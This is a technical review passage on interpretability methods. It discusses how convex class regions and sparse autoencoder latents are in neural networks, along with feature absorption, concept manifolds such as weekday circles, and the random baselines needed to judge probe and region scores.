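The denominator is the same for all classes, and a higher score always gives a larger numerator, so the most probable class is the one with the highest score. The region of class $k$ consists of the points where

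$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot z + (b_k - b_j) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

The network ends in a linear classifier both before and after fine-tuning, so each class region in the last layer is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex. The Euclidean score in that layer is 100% in both cases.

The regions in a network's last layer would be convex even if the network had memorised randomly assigned labels. The guarantee covers the classes that the network predicts, not the true classes, so if the network makes mistakes, the examples of a true class can lie in several regions.

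The graph score has no such guarantee and stayed below 100% in the last layer, in some cases well below. Tětková and colleagues suggest that the movement classes consist of several disconnected groups within one convex region. For newsgroup posts, they point to closely related topics, which are so close together that the shortest path between two posts on one topic can pass through posts on another.

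The Euclidean score can fall in earlier layers because the remaining layers may bend the boundaries. Suppose the remaining computation turns a number $x$ into $|x|$, which two ReLU neurons can do, and the network assigns the class if the result exceeds 1. The region is everything above 1 in the last layer, but one layer earlier it consists of two separate intervals, below $-1$ and above 1. If the remaining layers were all linear, the region would be convex in the earlier layer too. A low Euclidean score is therefore evidence of nonlinear processing between that layer and the output.

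Part of the rise across layers is therefore expected, because fewer nonlinear steps remain and the final score has to be 100%. Comparing the same layer before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem. For example, the fine-tuned movement network had a higher Euclidean score than the pretrained one in the first measured layer, where the softmax guarantee does not apply. However, fine-tuning trains a network to make the classes linearly separable at the end, and an increase in earlier layers may be a side effect.

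### Does convexity predict what a network learns?

If convexity helps generalisation, classes with convex regions before fine-tuning should be easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity in the pretrained network with its recall after fine-tuning (the share of its examples that the network recognised). The correlation was $0.22 \pm 0.06$ for graph convexity and $0.24 \pm 0.06$ for Euclidean convexity. Convexity therefore accounts for only 5% to 6% of the variance in recall (the squared correlations), although Tětková and colleagues call the association strong.

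*Nature Communications* published a later version of the paper in 2025. Jensen (2025) writes in *Peeking inside AI brains*, the Technical University of Denmark's news item about it, that more convex regions lead to better learning of a specialist task. The results in the journal version's supplement are more mixed. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Tětková and colleagues report a correlation of 0.265 between later accuracy and graph convexity averaged over all layers, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance. In their linear fits, graph convexity in the last layer explained 7% of the variance in recall for photographs, 12% for newsgroup posts, 18% for blood cells, less than 1% for spoken digits and 69% for wrist movements.

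We can conclude little from the two extreme values. The fine-tuned network recognised almost every spoken digit, so there was hardly any variation in recall to explain. There are only four movement classes, and a straight line through four unrelated points fits at least that well about one time in six.

When Tětková and colleagues pooled all five datasets, with only 50 of the image classes, the line explained 27% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.52 and more than twice the earlier figure. The increase probably reflects the mix of classes more than new evidence for the hypothesis. The earlier correlation's error margin of 0.06 is what one would expect from roughly 1,000 classes, so photographs must have dominated it. With only 50 image classes, differences between datasets affect the correlation much more. Blood cells, for instance, have both higher convexity and higher accuracy than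 photographs, which would produce a positive correlation even if convexity predicted nothing within either dataset. Tětková and colleagues warn that scores are not directly comparable across datasets, because they depend on the number of classes and points.

The correlation for photographs is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Convexity also correlated more strongly with later accuracy than three estimates of intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters that can describe a class's activation vectors. In the supplement, none of these estimates had a correlation above 0.083.

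This correlation does not show that convexity causes better learning. Some classes may be visually distinctive, which would make them both more compact before fine-tuning and easier to recognise afterwards. One could test this by checking whether convexity still predicts recall among classes that the linear classifier had recognised equally well. The comparison is also not a direct test of learning from a few examples, although Tětková and colleagues present it as one. For example, fine-tuning on newsgroup data used 10,000 posts.

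### Convexity and human similarity judgements

A class region can be convex even if the network arranges objects very differently from how people do. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether convexity is related to human-like arrangement. They used THINGS, a collection of images of natural objects with over 4.7 million human judgements about which of three images is the odd one out. A network's odd one out is the image left after removing the two whose activation vectors point in the most similar directions. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time, and people agree with each other 67% of the time.

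Dorszewski and colleagues compared this agreement with the graph convexity of 27 broad categories in three families of vision models, each in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning. In the first half of the networks, both measures rose from layer to layer and correlated strongly. In the late layers, the correlation was mostly positive for pretrained models and strongly negative for fine-tuned ones. The researchers computed the correlation at each layer across only a handful of models. Agreement with people peaked near the middle layers, while convexity kept rising in the fine-tuned models.

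To see whether one measure affects the other, they trained a matrix and a shift that transformed the activation vectors to match human judgements better. In the last layer of the pretrained models, this raised agreement by 13.7 percentage points on average and graph convexity by 3.1 points. Convexity rose in five of the six models and fell by 1.3 points in the sixth. In the fine-tuned models, agreement rose by a similar amount, but convexity fell slightly in most of them.

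This is weak evidence that human-like similarity causes convexity. The transformation is affine, so if it is invertible, it does not change the Euclidean score and can change the graph score only by changing the distances between images. The experiment therefore shows that convexity depends on the choice of distance, and a distance closer to human judgement makes broad human categories look somewhat more convex in pretrained models.

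Raising convexity did not reliably improve agreement with people. Fine-tuning increased graph convexity in the last layer by 26.9 points on average, but the change in agreement ranged from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 7.4. In the large BEiT model, convexity rose from 20.2% to 71.7% while agreement fell from 37.0% to 36.3%. Training for classification can evidently group the members of a category without preserving the similarities that people see between objects.

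### From classes to sparse features

For both class regions and SAE latents, a linear score guarantees convexity in the layer it is applied to, so a perfect result on a Euclidean convexity test in that layer is not evidence about what the network has learned. Results can vary only when the test is run in earlier layers or takes the distribution of real inputs into account.

The evidence that convexity rises with fine-tuning does not carry over to SAE latents, because fine-tuning uses labels and rewards the network for separating the classes. SAE training uses no labels and rewards reconstruction. Each activation vector also belongs to exactly one class, whereas many latents can be active on the same vector. Finally, a class region is directly connected to the network's output, while a latent's region may not be.

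The 24 automatic clusterings in the supplement resemble the case of latents more closely. Tětková and colleagues divided images from 100 classes into 10, 50 or 100 clusters and compared the clusters with the true classes. The normalised graph score correlated at 0.91 with adjusted mutual information and at 0.63 with the adjusted Rand index, two measures of agreement that correct for chance. This suggests that graph convexity can help identify meaningful groups. However, the silhouette coefficient, an older measure of how compact and separate clusters are, performed about as well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.68.

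The clusterings also differed in their number of clusters, which probably affects how well they can match 100 classes, so shape may account for only part of the correlation. More importantly, each clustering counted as one data point, so the result does not show that the more convex clusters within a single clustering are more meaningful. Researchers would need that comparison to rank the latents of an SAE.

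## Measurements on sparse autoencoders trained on real activations

With real activations, nobody knows the true concepts or the best score that a latent of a given shape could reach. A low F1 could therefore come from the concept's shape, the training or the human label, and the most useful measurements help distinguish these causes.

### Image classes and parts of speech

Hindupur and colleagues followed their synthetic experiments with two on trained networks. The first used DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The model turns each photograph into 261 activation vectors, most of which represent small patches of the image. They trained SAEs with 200 latents to reconstruct these vectors. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the F1 scores of the five best latents varied considerably between classes. SpaDE, the distance-based design,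 had the highest scores for every class and reached 1 for tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump.

The second experiment used two-layer transformers trained on English-like sentences generated by a formal grammar, a set of rewrite rules with fixed probabilities. The concepts were parts of speech, and the SAEs had 256 latents for 128-dimensional activations. SpaDE's best latents again reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

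Hindupur and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the concepts differ in how linearly separable they are. That would explain the pattern, but so would differences in how often latents are active. If a concept makes up a share $c$ of the data and a latent is active on a share $p$, the two can overlap on at most the smaller share, so

$$F1 \le \frac{2\min(c,p)}{c+p}.$$

An Imagenette class makes up about a tenth of the data. A latent that is active on 40% of the vectors cannot score above 0.4 for any class, and one that is active on 2% cannot score above 0.33, even if a flat boundary separates the class perfectly. Changing the sparsity of an SAE changes how often its latents are active, so if some parts of speech are more common than others, their scores would peak at different sparsity levels even if all were equally separable.

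The size of the SAE may also matter. DINOv2's activation vectors have 768 entries, so an SAE with 200 latents has too few to represent every important direction separately. The labels are another possible problem, because a patch of lawn is labeled "English springer" if there is a dog elsewhere in the photograph. However, SpaDE's perfect scores suggest that the labels were not a serious problem for at least four classes.

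Those perfect scores do not show that the classes lack flat boundaries, because a SpaDE region can enclose a class that a half-space could also isolate. SpaDE was also trained with a different penalty, which pulls prototypes towards the data, so the shape of its regions may not be the only reason for its advantage. The advantage is probably real in the grammar experiment, because the researchers reported the other designs' best results from a range of settings but fixed SpaDE's penalty in advance, using values from their synthetic data.

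### Flat boundaries that training does not find

Fitting a linear classifier to the same activation vectors directly tests the explanation based on separability. When Zhang and colleagues did this for Imagenette with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, a linear SVM reached an F1 of about 0.998. The best combinations of SAE latents reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. Almost perfect flat boundaries therefore exist for these classes, but the ReLU latents did not reproduce them. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the SVM was given the labels and scored on its own training data. It also uses a different model from the one Hindupur and colleagues studied, but it still makes a lack of flat boundaries a less likely explanation for their low ReLU scores.

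The SAEs in this study were much larger, with 1,536 to 98,304 latents for the images. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on text embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews, with the five possible star ratings as the concepts. Each sentence was labeled with its review's rating. A sentence such as "we ordered at the counter" could appear under any rating, so probably no region of any shape could match these labels exactly.

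The researchers used the linear SVM's errors to choose an easy and a hard concept from each dataset. Tench was the easiest image class, with an SVM error of about one in 100,000, and chain saw was the hardest. Even for tench, the best single latent in one ReLU SAE had an F1 of only 0.446, and combining five latents raised it to 0.768. A ReLU latent can therefore score badly on a concept that a single half-space would match almost perfectly. For 1-star sentences, the easiest text concept, combining three latents raised F1 from 0.541 to 0.590.

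Across all of Zhang and colleagues' SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts reached their best ReLU score with several latents. For 12 of the 15, a single TopK latent gave the best score of either design. For tench, one TopK latent scored 0.98, while the best ReLU result was 0.87. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of single TopK latents to competition, because each competing latent can add a boundary to the region. A good match from one TopK latent may therefore depend on many encoder rows, so it does not show that the concept is geometrically simple.

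Some of TopK's lead may come from the researchers training somewhat more TopK than ReLU SAEs, since the best of a larger collection tends to score higher. But this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.897 and 0.752.

They also trained SAEs without any photographs of tench and looked for latents that matched the class. The best combination of TopK latents still scored 0.80. For ReLU, the best F1 was 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Evidently, boundaries learned from other classes can be combined into a region that contains little except tench, though it misses many tench photographs. High precision for a concept is therefore not evidence that the SAE learned the concept from examples.

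### First letters in a language model

In DINOv3, the activation vectors distinguish the classes better than the SAE latents do. Zhang and colleagues found the same for first letters in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. A linear probe (a classifier with one flat boundary per letter) predicted a token's first letter with 95.8% accuracy, but the smallest region with 70% of a letter's tokens roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases (9% for TopK and 2% for ReLU). The result was also 5% when they instead chose the latent with the best F1 for each letter.

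The same SAEs do much better on a more lenient criterion. In 61% of cases, the letter's region did not contain any other whole letter (again, at least 70% of its tokens). This criterion rules out regions that confuse one letter with another, but a region can meet it and still include thousands of stray tokens. Of the 570 regions that met it, only 50 had a precision of at least 0.7. The most common kind of region contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the letter, so its precision was roughly 0.36.

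The stray tokens follow a pattern. Each letter's region contained 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3–27% of those with the letter in neither of the first two places. The latents seem to respond to something like "this letter is near the start", a coherent property that differs from the one people had labelled.

Many of the tokens that the regions missed were not English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the probe usually misclassified their first letter too. The model seems to encode the letter only weakly in these cases. A region can therefore miss part of a concept because that part is barely present in the activation vectors.

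Scores for verbal descriptions of the regions depend heavily on the test data. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule for each region from examples inside and outside it. The rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from inside and outside the region, whereas most of the vocabulary lies outside it.

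This effect can be large. Suppose a rule accepts 90% of the tokens inside a region and 5% of those outside. In a sample with equal numbers of both, its precision is $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.95$ and its F1 is 0.92. If the region contains 4% of the vocabulary and the rule is applied to every token, it accepts 3.6% of the vocabulary from inside the region and 4.8% from outside. Precision falls to 0.43 and F1 to 0.58, although neither the rule nor the region has changed.

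### Nested and overlapping regions

Comparing latents' regions with one another avoids the need for human labels. Zhang and colleagues took pairs in which one latent's region contained at least 70% of another's tokens, and tested whether the inner latent represented a subcategory of what the outer one represented. For example, the region of a latent for news media contains the regions of latents for Reuters and CNN. The pairs passed this test 70% of the time when the outer latent was active on less than 1% of tokens, but only 3% of the time when it was active on more than 10%. Most nested latents lay inside one of these wide regions, so nesting is poor evidence that one latent represents a subcategory of another, as it was with the synthetic clusters.

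This nesting must come from the distribution of the data. One half-space can contain another only if their boundaries are parallel, and the encoder rows of nested latents were almost perpendicular. The full activation regions of two such ReLU latents therefore extend far outside each other. The narrower region looks nested only because few real tokens fall in the part of it that lies outside the broader region.

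The researchers also examined 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as chance. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule describing the tokens that activated both latents had an F1 above 0.7. For example, one latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs of sorting and arranging, and the tokens that activated both were verbs for adding, inserting or deleting. Rules for the tokens that activated only one latent worked in just 1–4% of cases.

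Convexity cannot explain this difference for ReLU latents. The region where only the first latent is active is an intersection of two half-spaces, just like the region where both are active, but it rarely corresponds to a describable concept. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the shared tokens are usually the most typical examples of both latents and the remaining tokens are peripheral.

### Feature absorption

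*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2026) describes feature absorption, in which a latent with a clear meaning fails to fire on many of the inputs to which it should apply. For instance, a latent for words that begin with "s" may not fire on some of these words because a more specific latent takes over its role in the reconstruction.

The usual explanation is that absorption makes the code sparser. Let $p$ be the direction for "begins with s" and $c$ the direction for "begins with st", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Most "s" words have the activation vector $p$, while "st" words have $p + c$. Two SAEs can rebuild both vectors perfectly:

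| | Decoder columns | Code for $p$ | Code for $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | $p$ and $c$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| With absorption | $p$ and $p + c$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

The second SAE needs only one active latent for "st" words. If the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder column, the penalty on these words falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training therefore pushes toward the SAE in which the "s" latent is inactive on "st" words.

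A ReLU encoder can produce this code by using $p - c$ as the encoder row for the first latent and $c$ for the second. The first latent's score is then 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. The encoder has tilted the boundary to leave out part of the concept, but the latent's region is still a half-space, so it passes every test of convexity and flatness. If "st" words make up a fifth of all "s" words, the latent's recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89.

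Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in their Gemma SAEs. They counted a token as absorbed if a linear probe correctly classified its first letter, none of the letter's main latents fired, and another active latent supplied at least 40% of the vector's component along the probe's direction. Absorption grew as SAEs became wider and sparser. In the widest TopK SAEs, with about 65,000 latents, it affected 22–32% of a letter's tokens on average when 20 to 40 latents were active per token. Absorption never exceeded 7.8% in ReLU SAEs, but the sparsest of these had no latent that represented a whole letter, so there was little to absorb.

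In TopK SAEs with 20 active latents, the letter's latent had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrower latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The ReLU rule with the same weights would have activated the letter's latent wherever its score was positive. Absorption in these SAEs therefore removes part of what would otherwise be a half-space, which can make the region non-convex and lower its Euclidean convexity score.

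Zhang and colleagues argue that real absorption is usually an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other, whereas in the example above the narrower concept lies entirely inside the broader one. In one SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens that begin with the letter, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responded to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens that activated it began with "s".

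They report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents had an activation region inside that of the letter's main latent. But an absorbing latent is by definition active where the main latent is inactive, so the regions would tend not to be nested even if the concepts were. Stronger evidence that the concepts are not nested is that about half of the tokens that activated these latents began with a different letter, which would not happen if the latents represented subcategories of the letter.

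How the two latents are related also depends on sparsity. The following averages come from TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents:

| Active latents per token | Letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent fires | Chance that the letter latent fires when a narrower one does | Letters with at least half their tokens in the letter latent's region | F1 of the letter latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 | 0.39 |
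| 160 | 4% | 91% | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 99% | 8.9 | 0.19 |

With 40 active latents, the letter latent does not fire on many tokens that activate a narrower latent. With 160, it usually fires alongside the narrower latent, as expected for a category and its subcategory. With 640, it fires on about nine letters and looks polysemantic. The same model at the same layer can appear to have absorbed, nested or polysemantic features depending on the number of active latents set in training.

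### A circle cut into separate days

The measurements so far test whether a region matches a concept. Some concepts have ordered values, such as the days of the week, and a latent can match one value perfectly without revealing how the values are arranged.

Suppose a model places the seven weekdays at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Projected onto Monday's direction, Monday is at 1, its two neighbours are at $\cos(360^\circ/7) \approx 0.62$, and the other four days are below zero. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest of the week, and the same threshold works for each other day along its own direction. Seven ReLU latents could each match one day with an F1 of 1, a Euclidean convexity score of 1 and a flat boundary.

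Because each latent is tested individually, these perfect scores are no evidence that the days lie on a circle in weekday order. The seven latents could score just as well if Tuesday and Thursday swapped places, or if the days sat at the corners of a simplex, all equally far from one another.

The margin is slightly more informative. For $n$ equally spaced values, the gap between a point and its neighbours along the point's own direction is $1 - \cos(360^\circ/n)$, which is 0.38 for weekdays, 0.13 for months and 0.03 for hours of the day. As $n$ grows, the gap shrinks until a little noise is enough to blur the boundaries, and latents are more likely to cover several neighbouring values.

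In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found circles of this kind for days and months in language models. They grouped SAE latents whose decoder columns point in similar directions and examined what each group reconstructs together, which revealed circles that they could not see when analysing latents one at a time.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked in Llama 3.1 8B for other curved structures with few dimensions, which they call manifolds. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as a temperature, an age or a colour, and projected the activation vectors onto the few directions in which the vectors varied most. Nearby points had similar meanings, and colours formed a curved surface organised by hue and lightness.

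This kind of projection often bends a scale into an arch just because similarity decreases with distance along the scale, so the curvature alone is not strong evidence of special structure. The order of the points is more informative. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activation vectors along these curves and observed the model's output, which is a more direct test of whether the model uses the curves.

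### Three ways to divide up a curve

An SAE can represent a manifold globally or locally. In global capture, a small fixed group of latents is active on the whole manifold, and their values act as coordinates. For example, if the weekday circle has radius 1 and its centre is at $(3, 3)$ in a plane whose axes are two decoder columns, the two corresponding latents can reconstruct every day with values between 2 and 4. In local capture, or tiling, each latent is active on only part of the manifold, as in the example with one latent per day.

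Bhalla and colleagues call the mixed case dilution. Many partly redundant latents share the manifold, some of them active on a short stretch of it and others on a long one. The three cases lead to very different F1 scores when the concepts are single weekdays and each latent is active only on weekdays:

| Form of capture | Days on which a latent is active | F1 for one of those days |
|---|---|---|
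| Local | 1 | 1 |
| Diluted | 2 to 4, for example | 0.67 to 0.4 |
| Global | 7 | 0.25 |

F1 is highest for the code that splits the circle into unrelated pieces and lowest for the code that preserves it in two coordinates. If the concept were "day of the week", this ranking would reverse, because a global latent would score 1 and a local one 0.25. Researchers therefore have to choose the concept before they can use F1 to judge which code is better. Tests of shape do not help them choose, because ReLU latents pass these tests in all three cases.

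To find out when each form occurs, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions. When few latents could be active at once, the SAE broke each manifold into pieces. Global capture was best with about four active latents, and allowing more led to dilution. They also prove that global capture is possible under certain conditions. One is that, for a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions, the cosine between any two decoder columns is below $1/(2k-1)$, or one third for a circle. Columns that point at neighbouring weekdays have a cosine of 0.62, so the proof does not apply to an SAE that has tiled the circle with them. The proof also assumes an idealised procedure for finding the code, which a trained encoder may not match.

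The same researchers observed dilution on real activations. Goodfire's plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. One latent, labelled as cold weather and its effects, is active at one end of the temperature curve, and another, labelled as extreme heat, is active at the other. Each label is reasonable, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to the same scale.

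To recover such scales without labels, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, a statistical model of on-off patterns, to the latents' activations. The model assigns each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if the two are active together more often than their separate rates and their links with other latents would predict, and negative if less often. Latents that share a manifold globally have positive couplings and latents that tile it have negative ones, so couplings of either sign can reveal a group. On the synthetic data, the groups found this way matched the true manifolds. The method uses how activation regions overlap on real inputs, which tests of a single region's shape don't measure.

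Tiling may also explain why SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds often learn different latents. There are many ways to divide a continuous scale into overlapping stretches, and several may give equally good reconstructions. Two SAEs could then represent the same temperature curve but divide it into almost entirely different regions.

### Two measures that do not depend on shape

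Two other measures assess how a latent responds to inputs without using the geometry of its activation region. The first is feature sensitivity, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) defines as how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. A language model reads some of the activating texts and writes new ones with the same properties, without needing a verbal description of the latent. The score is the share of new texts on which the latent fires. The study found that many latents with a clear meaning had poor sensitivity, and that average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider.

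Sensitivity resembles recall, and absorption should lower it. In the "st" example, new texts modelled on a range of "s" words would include some that begin with "st", and the latent would not activate on them. The decline with width also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that absorption increases in wider SAEs, although the tiling of curves could contribute too. A latent that is active on every text would have perfect sensitivity, so sensitivity needs to be paired with a measure of precision. The generated texts may also differ from the originals in a way that affects the model's activations but seems unimportant to a reader.

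The other measure is the concept separability score of Fereidouni and colleagues (2026), which compares how strongly a latent or neuron responds to different concepts. It is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of a latent's values on two concepts and $M$ is their average, the distance is

$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)},$$

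where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE latents separate concepts better than the neurons of the underlying models do.

The distance can detect differences that don't show up in an activation region. Suppose a latent always has the value 1 on French text and 5 on Spanish text. Both languages lie in its region, so its F1 for either is at most 0.67 if they are equally common. But the distance between the two distributions is 1, because the latent's value always identifies the language. If a latent instead has the value 5 on half of all French texts and 0 on the rest and on all Spanish texts, its sensitivity on varied French texts would be about 0.5 and the distance about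 0.56.

The distance can be high even when no single threshold on the latent's value separates the concepts. For example, if the values are 1 or 3 on one concept and always 2 on the other, the distance is 1, but the second concept lies in a layer between two parts of the first in activation space. Unlike F1, which measures whether the latent's on-off boundary is in the right place, the score measures whether the latent's value carries information about a concept.

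## Comparisons with random baselines

A score on any of these tests is evidence of learned structure only if data or models without that structure score worse. The conclusions a comparison can support depend on what the researchers randomise.

| Random part | What stays the same | What a better score in the real case supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the inputs | Activation vectors and number of positive labels | The labels are related to where the vectors lie |
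| Encoder rows or decoder columns | The network and its activation vectors | SAE training found better directions than chance |
| Weights of the network | The text and the SAE training procedure | The network's own training created the structure |

The wrong baseline can make an untrained latent look meaningful. Suppose a ReLU latent with random encoder weights is active on a tenth of 100,000 tokens. A flat boundary separates these tokens from the rest without error, because the latent's active region is a half-space by design. If we shuffle the labels, so that a random tenth of the tokens counts as active, no flat boundary in a few thousand dimensions will separate them. The latent scores far better than the shuffled labels even though nothing about it is learned. Latents should therefore be compared with random encoder rows. Shuffled labels are a suitable baseline for human concepts, because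 those labels don't come from an encoder.

### How many random labels a flat boundary can fit

Even arbitrary labels are often linearly separable. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, counted how often this happens. Suppose $N$ points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, which means that no $d+1$ of them lie on a common hyperplane. There are $2^N$ ways to label them as positive or negative, and a flat boundary that need not pass through the origin can separate

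$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of them. For four points in a plane, this gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the ones that group opposite corners together, as in the example of striped and plain animals.

With $d+1$ points, the formula gives $2^N$, so every labelling is separable. With $2(d+1)$ points, exactly half of the labellings are separable. The activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a flat boundary can fit any labels on 2,305 tokens and half of all labellings of 4,610 tokens. The separable share falls abruptly around that point, from about 99.9% at 4,400 tokens to less than one in ten million at 5,000.

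A linear classifier can fit random labels perfectly when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained their concept classifiers on 400 examples, so this could have happened in any layer with at least 399 dimensions. They avoided the problem by measuring accuracy on inputs that weren't used for training.

### Rare features need their own baseline

Cover's formula counts all labellings equally, and in most of them about half of the points are positive, so it can be very misleading for a concept or latent with few positive inputs. Zhang and colleagues' study of first letters used 168,964 tokens. For that many points in 2,304 dimensions, the share of all labellings that a flat boundary can separate is practically zero. But if only 20 tokens are positive, a flat boundary can probably separate them from the rest, whichever 20 we choose.

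To see why, suppose the activation vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Let $w$ be the sum of the 20 positive vectors, and score each token by $w \cdot x$. A positive token's score is its own squared length, about 2,304, plus noise from its products with the other 19 vectors, which has a standard deviation of about 209. A negative token's score is only noise, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 2304} \approx 215$. The highest of nearly 169,000 negative scores will be around 1,000, and the lowest of the 20 positive scores around 1,900. A threshold of 1,400 therefore separates the two groups, even though the positive tokens have nothing in common.

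Real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so this calculation doesn't give a reliable baseline for them. A researcher can instead keep the real vectors and shuffle the labels, which leaves the number of positives unchanged. If the labels were unrelated to the vectors, the real labels would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 shuffled versions. When both the real and the shuffled labels are separable, comparing margins can help, because a boundary that fits arbitrary labels tends to pass very close to some points.

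Held-out error is a better guide than separability on the training data. A boundary fitted to shuffled labels captures no rule that applies to new inputs, so its held-out accuracy falls to about 50% when positives and negatives are equally common. Accuracy is less useful for a rare feature. If one token in a thousand is positive, a classifier that labels every token negative is 99.9% accurate, but its F1 is 0. A classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of only 0.002.

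### Control tasks and memorised words

A classifier can still do well on held-out tokens by memorising words if the same words occur in the training and test sets. A classifier for nouns could learn that "table" and "river" are nouns without using anything that nouns have in common, and it would then do well on new sentences that contain those words. Shuffling labels token by token doesn't reveal this, because "river" would be positive in one sentence and negative in the next, leaving nothing to memorise.

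Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assign each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A classifier can succeed on this control task only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Many popular part-of-speech classifiers had low selectivity on ELMo, an early language model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but classifiers on the second layer were substantially more selective. Which layer looks better can therefore depend on whether researchers subtract the control-task accuracy.

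Random baselines also apply to regions. To test whether a combination of latents represents nouns, a researcher could pick random sets of words with the same total frequency as the nouns and search for the best combination of latents for each set. If these combinations reach nearly the same F1 as the one for nouns, the match for nouns mostly reflects how well the SAE can pick out individual words. Testing only on words that don't occur in the training data addresses the same problem more directly.

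### Empty hulls in many dimensions

Convex hulls can also make a test too easy to pass. Requiring several ReLU latents to be active together can match a concept exactly on a dataset if the convex hull of the concept's inputs contains no other inputs. In high-dimensional spaces, almost any set of inputs meets this condition.

Another point $x$ from the round Gaussian distribution in 2,304 dimensions has length about 48. The other points' positions along the direction of $x$ are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If none of them reaches 48, a hyperplane perpendicular to $x$ separates $x$ from all the others, so $x$ lies outside their convex hull. The chance that a given point reaches 48 is less than $e^{-48^2/2}$, or about $10^{-500}$, so $x$ almost certainly lies outside the hull for any dataset of practical size.

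*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reports that new data almost never falls inside the convex hull of a sample with more than about 100 dimensions, both for the pixels of real images and for the activations of trained networks. The sample size needed for new data to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, so even data on a curve can need a very large sample if the curve bends through many dimensions.

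The baseline is easy to compute because a linear programme can check whether a point lies in a convex hull. For a concept with 500 examples, a researcher would draw random sets of 500 inputs and count how many other inputs fall inside each set's hull. If the random hulls also contain no other inputs, finding none in the concept's hull is no evidence that the concept is meaningful.

High dimensions also limit how well a hull can describe a concept. If new examples of the concept almost never fall inside the hull of the old ones, the hull has perfect precision and recall on the original dataset but almost no recall on new data. A useful region has to extend well beyond the examples, and the examples alone do not determine how far.

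### Random directions that cover more

An untrained SAE can beat a trained one on a geometric score. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which predict human-labelled concepts as a step towards their final answer and learn one direction for each concept. Their coverage score measures how well the SAE's decoder columns can rebuild these directions. If $\hat{v}_i$ is the approximation of concept direction $v_i$ by a sum of decoder columns with non-negative weights, then

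$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{v}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}.$$

They computed this score for trained and untrained TopK SAEs on three vision networks, using bird photographs and ImageNet. The table also shows $R^2$, the share of variance in the bottleneck model's concept values that a linear function of the SAE's latents can predict.

| Network and data | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, untrained |
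|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT, birds | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

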